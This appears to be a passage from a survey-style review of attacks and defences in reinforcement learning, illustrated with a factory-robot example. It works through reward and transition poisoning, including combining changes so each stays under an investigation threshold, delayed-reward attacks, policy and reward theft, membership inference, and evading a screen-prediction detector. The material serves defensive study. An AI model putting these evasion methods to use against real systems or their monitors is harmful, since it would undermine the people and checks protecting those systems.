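Lei and colleagues argue that studying states, actions, rewards and the environment separately is not enough, because a change to one can spread to the others. They hope to use these connections to find the most damaging place and time to attack.

McMahan and colleagues' meta-MDP does this for a small MDP and a victim with a fixed policy. For example, if the robot always goes fast, breaking it once does more damage than making it go reckless for one step, and a false observation does no damage.

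This ranking does not carry over to other tasks. In McMahan and colleagues' grid, deceiving the victim about its position did more damage than moving it. A defender therefore has to repeat the calculation for each system, and nobody can do it exactly for one that uses camera images.

### Attacks on several parts at once

Lei and colleagues also suggest that attacking several parts together may do more damage than the sum of the separate attacks. This can happen to the robot. Suppose an attacker tampers with its training and, as before, always going slow is worth 10.

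| Change during training | Apparent value of always going fast | What the robot learns | True value of that policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.22 | Fast | 14.22 |
| Reward for fast lowered from 2 to 1.75 | 11.93 | Fast | 14.22 |
| Breaking probability raised from 0.1 to 0.15 | 11.67 | Fast | 14.22 |
| Both | 9.47 | Slow | 10 |

Neither change affects what the robot learns, but together they cost it 4.22.

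Separately, the two changes lower the apparent value of going fast by 2.29 and 2.55. Together they lower it by 4.75, slightly less than the sum, so they do not reinforce each other. The combination works because the robot changes its policy only when the total reduction passes 4.22. Two reward cuts of 0.25 would also be enough.

If c is the cut in the reward for going fast and δ is the increase in its breaking probability, always going fast looks worse than always going slow when

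(2 − c − 4.5(0.1 + δ)) / (0.1 + 0.09(0.1 + δ)) < 10

which simplifies to

c + 5.4δ > 0.46

If the attacker minimises a weighted sum of the two kinds of change, mixing them never beats using the better one alone. Mixing can help when each change has its own limit. Suppose the factory investigates if the average reward is wrong by more than 0.3 or the breaking probability by more than 0.06. The attacker would need to change the reward by 0.46 or the probability by 0.085, so either change alone would trigger an investigation. The combined attack in the table stays within both limits. To prevent it, the factory has to choose the limits together. Limits of 0.2 and 0.045 would work, because together they allow the equivalent of a 0.443 change in reward, which is less than the 0.46 the attacker needs.

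Combined attacks predate the survey. Rakhsha and colleagues had used a single measure for the size of changes to rewards and transitions, and backdoor attacks such as TrojDRL altered observations and rewards at the same time steps. Defences have covered fewer combinations. The corruption-robust algorithms allow for false rewards and false transitions together, and McMahan and colleagues can compute an optimal defence against combined attacks in small problems if the attacker does not alter observations. Most defences for deep reinforcement learning still address one kind of change at a time.

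### Attackers with partial knowledge

Lei and colleagues ask what attacks are possible when the attacker knows only some of the state or some of the transition probabilities.

An attacker who knows less about the environment may still succeed, but with a larger change to the rewards. Suppose an attacker wants the robot to learn to go slow, and can change only the reward for going fast. If going fast breaks the robot with probability p, the attacker has to cut that reward by more than 1 − 5.4p. An attacker who knows that p is 0.1 needs a cut of just over 0.46. One who knows only that p is at least 0.05 needs a cut of just over 0.73 to be sure of success.

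The attacker can make a smaller cut after watching the robot. If the robot breaks 100 times in 1,000 fast steps, a standard 95 per cent confidence interval for p runs from about 0.082 to 0.120. A cut of about 0.56 is then enough unless p lies below the interval.

Liu and Lai proved a more general result in 2021 for attackers who replace a learner's actions without knowing the MDP in advance. Their attack works against any learner whose total regret grows more slowly than the number of steps. It makes the learner follow the attacker's chosen policy almost all the time, and the number of replaced actions also grows more slowly than the number of steps. A learner's ability to find the best policy without an attacker therefore doesn't protect it from this attack.

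Attackers can also copy a trained policy with little access to it. In 2024, Zhuang, Nicolae and Fritz introduced Stealthy Imitation, which sends the policy inputs and records its actions. The attacker doesn't need access to the environment or knowledge of the range of inputs the policy normally receives, and can then develop attacks on the copy.

The problem is harder for an attacker who sees only part of each interaction as it happens, because McMahan and colleagues' efficient attacks need a full view. Defenders can't rely on this difficulty, since a suboptimal attack can still do a lot of damage.

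### Sensor faults, lost messages and late rewards

Lei and colleagues point to fault-tolerant control, the engineering of systems that keep working when a component fails, as a way to deal with faulty sensors and poor connections. Its methods can handle sudden faults, gradual faults and motors that don't respond to small commands.

Random faults can be much less harmful than an attack that affects the same share of messages. In the earlier example, the agent earns 1 for matching its action to the state, L or R. Suppose now that the state stays the same from one step to the next with probability 0.9, and that the agent follows the last label it received. Its value is 10 if no messages are lost, and about 9.9 if the network loses a random 10 per cent, because the old label is usually still right. An attacker who blocks messages only when the state has just changed also blocks 10 per cent of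 them, but reduces the value to about 9.1.

An agent that knew the attacker's rule could treat a missing message as a sign that the state had changed, and lose nothing. The attacker could then exploit this by blocking messages at other times.

A fixed delay is easier to handle in principle. If every observation arrives d steps late, the agent can treat the last state it received and its d most recent actions as one larger state. The result is an ordinary MDP with |S||A|ᵈ states. For example, 100 states, four actions and a delay of five steps give 102,400 states. The problem is solved for short, known delays in small MDPs, but long or variable delays are harder.

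Late rewards can do more damage because they change what the agent learns. Suppose every reward reaches the robot one step late during training, and the robot credits it to whatever it is doing at the time:

1. The robot goes fast and breaks. Its reward of 2 arrives during the repair, so repairing looks profitable.
2. The −5 for the repair arrives at the next working step and counts against whichever speed the robot has just chosen. Over many runs, all three speeds share this cost equally.
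3. If the robot always goes fast, being Broken now appears to be worth 14.22 and being Working only 13.58.
4. The robot comes to prefer the speed that breaks it most often, and learns to go reckless.

The true value of the robot's policy falls from 14.22 to −5.80, although nobody has altered a reward. Sarkar and others showed that attackers can exploit Q-learning by delaying rewards, even if they have to keep the rewards in order. A time stamp matching each reward to its action would prevent the robot's mistake, provided the attacker couldn't forge it.

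### Convergence, regret and recovery

Lei and colleagues would like future work to analyse convergence and regret instead of relying only on learning methods that seem to work. The robot with late rewards converges to the worst of its three policies, so proving convergence alone is not enough. A low bound on regret, measured in true rewards, would rule this out. Such bounds exist for small MDPs with a limited amount of corruption, but usually not for neural networks trained in practice.

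Behzadan and Munir want methods that correct an agent's behaviour after an attack without restarting its training. In experiments they describe, deep Q-networks had nearly finished learning Pong or Breakout when an attacker began altering their observations. The agents recovered when the attacker altered each observation with probability 0.2 or 0.4, but not with probability 0.8 or 1. The proposed explanation is that a deep Q-network trains on random samples of its stored experience, so it can adapt only after that experience includes enough altered observations.

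The agents that recovered went on to do almost as well under constant attack as agents that had never been attacked. But the attack altered observations and wasn't designed to teach the agents a particular policy, so the results don't show that agents can recover from targeted poisoning or a backdoor.

Developers could in principle use the mathematics of poisoning to correct an agent. Rakhsha and colleagues' method finds the smallest change in rewards that produces a target policy, and the target could be the correct policy. This is of little use when the developer already knows the whole correct policy and could install it directly. It might help more when the developer knows only that the agent's behaviour in a few states is wrong.

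How an agent explores also affects its resilience to attacks. Behzadan and Munir compared deep Q-networks that explored by adding noise to their weights with networks that explored by taking random actions. On three Atari games, the networks with noisy weights withstood attacks better, both during and after training. The result is encouraging, but it does not guarantee secure exploration.

### What a policy reveals about its rewards and surroundings

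Some attackers want to learn secrets from an agent without changing its behaviour. For example, a delivery company's reward function might reveal the company's costs, and a robot's movements might reveal the layout of a private building.

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from behaviour. Researchers developed it so that machines could learn goals from demonstrations, but an attacker can use it too. The method looks for rewards that would make the observed behaviour optimal or nearly optimal, and there are usually many. Suppose an observer knows everything about the robot except the reward for going fast, and sees that it always goes fast. The observer can infer only that the reward is at least 1.54, because going slow would be better if it were any lower.

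An agent that sometimes chooses inferior actions can reveal more. Suppose the robot chooses each speed with probability proportional to exp(Q), where Q is the action value from the first section. It then goes fast on 59 per cent of working steps, slow on 39 per cent and reckless on 2 per cent. The natural logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of fast and slow is 0.42, which is the difference between the two action values. With enough data, an observer could recover all the differences this way.

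Policies can also reveal transitions. In 2019, Pan and others inferred the floor plans in which simulated navigation agents had learned. They considered two situations:

- **The attacker knows only general constraints on the environment.** A genetic algorithm generates many possible floor plans, keeps those that best fit the agent's policy, and combines and alters them to make new ones.
- **The attacker has a list of possible environments.** The attacker trains "shadow" policies in these environments and uses them to infer which one the agent learned in.

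Attacks on agents trained with policy gradients recovered about 96 per cent of the floor plan on average. The tests used small grid worlds, so the figure doesn't show how much a robot would reveal about a real building.

### Why differential privacy may not hide a reward

Differential privacy is the most common defence among the privacy papers that Lei and colleagues review. It limits how much one record can affect the result of a calculation. A training algorithm M satisfies it if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set Z of possible results,

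P(M(D) is in Z) ≤ exp(ε) × P(M(D′) is in Z)

The number ε is the privacy budget, and a smaller budget gives stronger privacy. Including a patient's record can multiply the probability of any result by at most about 1.105 if ε is 0.1, and by at most about 2.7 if ε is 1. Algorithms usually stay within the budget by adding random noise, for example to action values or to counts of how often each action led to each state.

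A strict version of this rule would be hard to apply to an agent that recommends treatments, because the advice to a patient has to depend on that patient's condition. Joint differential privacy requires only that the advice given to everyone else reveal little about the patient, but it relies on a trusted central system to hold the data. Local differential privacy adds noise before the data leave the user, so users don't have to trust the central system, but it usually slows learning.

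Vietri and others gave the first reinforcement learning algorithm with a regret bound under joint differential privacy. Chowdhury and Zhou later gave algorithms for both joint and local differential privacy whose total regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes. These guarantees protect people's records, but not necessarily the reward function.

Prakash and others tested whether differentially private methods keep a policy's rewards secret. They trained policies with these methods, then tried to reconstruct the original rewards with inverse reinforcement learning. Lei and colleagues report that the reconstruction error did not depend on the privacy budget, so strengthening the privacy guarantee did not make the rewards harder to recover.

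The result arises because differential privacy protects individual records, but all the records share the same reward function. If the robot learns from the records of 1,000 factory shifts, an observer may be unable to tell whether the data included a particular shift. But the robot can still learn from the others that going fast is best, and the observer can still infer that the reward for going fast is at least 1.54. The experiments used a small grid game, so they don't show that the error would be independent of the privacy budget in every task, but the privacy guarantee gives no reason to expect otherwise.

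To hide its rewards, an agent has to behave in a way that fits other rewards too. Liu and others proposed two ways to do this: choosing actions that leave the observer uncertain about the true reward, and mixing honest behaviour with irrational behaviour. Hiding rewards can lower the agent's value. If the robot chose fast and slow equally often to hide which it preferred, its value would fall from 14.22 to 12.20.

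### Stolen policies and training records

In 2018, Behzadan and Munir wrote that attacks on the confidentiality of deep reinforcement learning had yet to be studied. Chen and others demonstrated one in 2021. They trained a classifier to identify which algorithm had trained an agent from the agent's actions. They then made replicas of agents using imitation learning, which trains one policy to copy another's behaviour. The replicas performed about as well as the originals and behaved similarly.

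A stolen policy is valuable in itself and gives the thief a model on which to develop further attacks. Behzadan and Hsu proposed watermarking a policy by training it to respond distinctively to a particular sequence of states, so that the owner can later test a suspected copy for this response. This may help prove theft after the fact, but it doesn't stop a policy from being copied. Adding randomness to the actions makes copying harder but also tends to lower the agent's return.

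Lei and colleagues write that membership inference is "hardly used" in reinforcement learning, and they mark it as absent in their comparison of attack types. In a membership inference attack, the attacker tries to find out whether a particular record was in the training data. This could reveal a person's illness if, for example, the data came only from patients with that illness.

The claim was already too strong when the survey appeared. In 2021, Gomrokchi and others attacked agents trained on two simulated control tasks. They were more than 84 per cent accurate at telling whether an individual run had been in the training data, and more than 97 per cent accurate for groups of runs. Groups are easier to judge because runs from the same training data share patterns.

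In 2024, Du and others used a related method defensively. Their ORL-Auditor helps a dataset's owner find out whether someone has trained an agent on it without permission. It compares the future rewards predicted for the suspect agent's actions with those predicted for agents known to have trained on the dataset. Its accuracy was over 95 per cent.

Membership inference is possible in reinforcement learning, though researchers have studied it less than in image classification. Reported accuracy can exaggerate the danger to individuals when few of the records an attacker checks were in the training data. If 1 per cent of them were, and the attack is right 84 per cent of the time for both members and non-members, only about 5 per cent of the records it identifies as members would be members.

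### Unseen attacks

Wu and colleagues conclude that most defences work against specific attacks and that no method protects against every attack. The later rounds of attacks on KataGo and the adaptive attacks on language models support this. A certificate covers attacks that nobody has thought of, but only those within its perturbation set.

Some detectors don't need examples of attacks. Behzadan and Munir describe one from 2017, by Lin and others, that predicts the current game screen from earlier screens and actions. It then compares what the policy would do on the predicted screen and on the received screen, and treats a large difference as a sign of a possible attack. On five Atari games, it detected 60 to 100 per cent of attacks made with three methods.

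The detector relies on accurate predictions of the next screen, so it may flag an unusual but genuine event as an attack. An attacker can also try to evade it with a false screen that fits the earlier ones, as in an illusory attack. Wu and colleagues hope that meta-learning, which trains a system to adapt quickly to new tasks, will help with unfamiliar attacks, but an agent may suffer serious damage before it has enough data to adapt.

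### Computing cost and scale

Defences differ in when they need extra computation. Adversarial training needs it while the agent learns. If the attacker takes ten gradient steps to alter each observation, each update needs ten extra passes through the network and may take roughly 11 times as much computation as usual. The finished agent runs at its normal speed. A detector that predicts every screen adds computation at every step once the agent is in use, which could be a problem for a car that has to react within milliseconds.

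Qu and others avoid generating attacks during training by using distillation, in which a "student" network learns to imitate a trained "teacher". One part of the training loss widens the gap between the probability of the teacher's chosen action and the probabilities of the other actions, so an attacker has to change the student's output more to change its action. The other part makes the output less sensitive to small changes in the input. Wu and colleagues caution that distillation alone is not enough to make a model robust, and recommend combining it with other defences.

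Scale is a problem even with unlimited computing power for each step, because the number of possible situations grows so fast. Five robots with four actions each have 1,024 joint actions, and ten have more than a million. Training methods such as ATLA can handle large networks and long observations but offer no guarantees, while methods with strong guarantees usually need problems small enough to list in a table.

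Wu and colleagues also point out that real environments often violate the Markov assumption and change after training. Restoring the assumption by adding history to the state makes the problem larger. A defence that works on a simulated robot whose observations contain 11 numbers may therefore not work for an agent that has to remember several minutes of video.

### Explanation

Wu and colleagues want agents to give understandable reasons for their decisions, particularly in medicine and power networks. An explanation could help an operator notice that an agent braked because of a mark on the camera lens, not because of a car.

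Korkmaz's work on which parts of a screen affect an agent's choice makes some progress on this problem, but finding a sensitive area does not explain a decision. In 2020, Huai and others showed that an attacker could corrupt explanations of a deep reinforcement learning agent by altering part of the image at selected steps. The attacker could also alter the agent's network so that its explanations changed but its performance didn't. Relying on such explanations might leave an operator worse off than ignoring them.

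There is little evidence yet that explanations help operators detect attacks. A convincing test would give explanations to only some operators, then compare how many attacks and false alarms each group identified. It would include attacks on the explanations themselves.

### Common metrics

Behzadan and Munir complained in 2018 that researchers' metrics were hard to compare, and Wu and colleagues made the same complaint in 2025. Benchmarks such as Robust Gymnasium and RoAd-RL now offer shared tasks and attacks, but researchers haven't agreed on a single measure of robustness.

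Ogunmolu and others proposed a measure that lets the attacker choose how much to interfere. The attacker maximises

Σ [ damage to the victim − ζ × size of the interference ]

where the sum runs over time steps. If the penalty ζ is very large, the attacker does nothing. The tester lowers ζ until the damage becomes unacceptable and uses 1/ζ as the robustness score. (Behzadan and Munir describe this ζ as the smallest that allows unacceptable damage, but it should be the largest, because every lower penalty makes the attacker at least as dangerous.)

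Suppose an attacker incurs a penalty ζ each time it makes a working robot go reckless. If the robot normally goes fast, one such step lowers its expected return by 3.62, so the attacker does nothing if ζ is above 3.62 and interferes at every working step if ζ is below. The robot's robustness score is 1 / 3.62 = 0.28. If the robot normally goes slow, the loss from one step is 2.86 and the score is 0.35, so the slow robot counts as more robust.

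These scores depend on the units of reward. If the factory multiplied every reward by ten, the fast robot's score would fall to 0.028, although its behaviour and vulnerability would be the same. Dividing the return under attack by the normal return removes the units, but the ratio is hard to interpret when returns can be negative or close to zero. A measure suitable for every task would also have to define when attacks on a camera, a motor and a sentence are equally strong, and there is no accepted way to do that.

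### Hardware and off-switches

An attacker can fool a sensor, tamper with data on its way to the agent or steal the policy from the computer that runs it. Wu and colleagues suggest combining software defences with encryption, more robust sensors and trusted execution environments, which are protected areas of a processor that other programs can't read or change.

A trusted execution environment can protect the policy's weights, and encryption can protect the data a camera sends. Neither helps if somebody holds a picture of a road in front of the lens, because the camera accurately records a false scene. A second sensor of a different type could help, but the agent needs a way to choose between the two when their readings conflict.

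Researchers have rarely tested attacks or defences on complete physical systems. By 2022, they had tried at least six attacks on driving tasks, none of them on a real vehicle. In one of the more realistic attacks, Boloor and others painted black lines on a simulated road, which made a car turn the wrong way. Most of the other attacks required access to the car's sensor data or training. It was also unclear whether an attacker could compute an attack fast enough to affect a moving car.

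Behzadan and Munir add that safety mechanisms can create new openings for attackers. For example, an attacker who gains access to a robot's off-switch can stop it at a dangerous moment. Passwords and other ordinary security measures can restrict access, but they don't settle how a robot should behave after a false command to stop, since stopping may be safe in a warehouse but not on a motorway.
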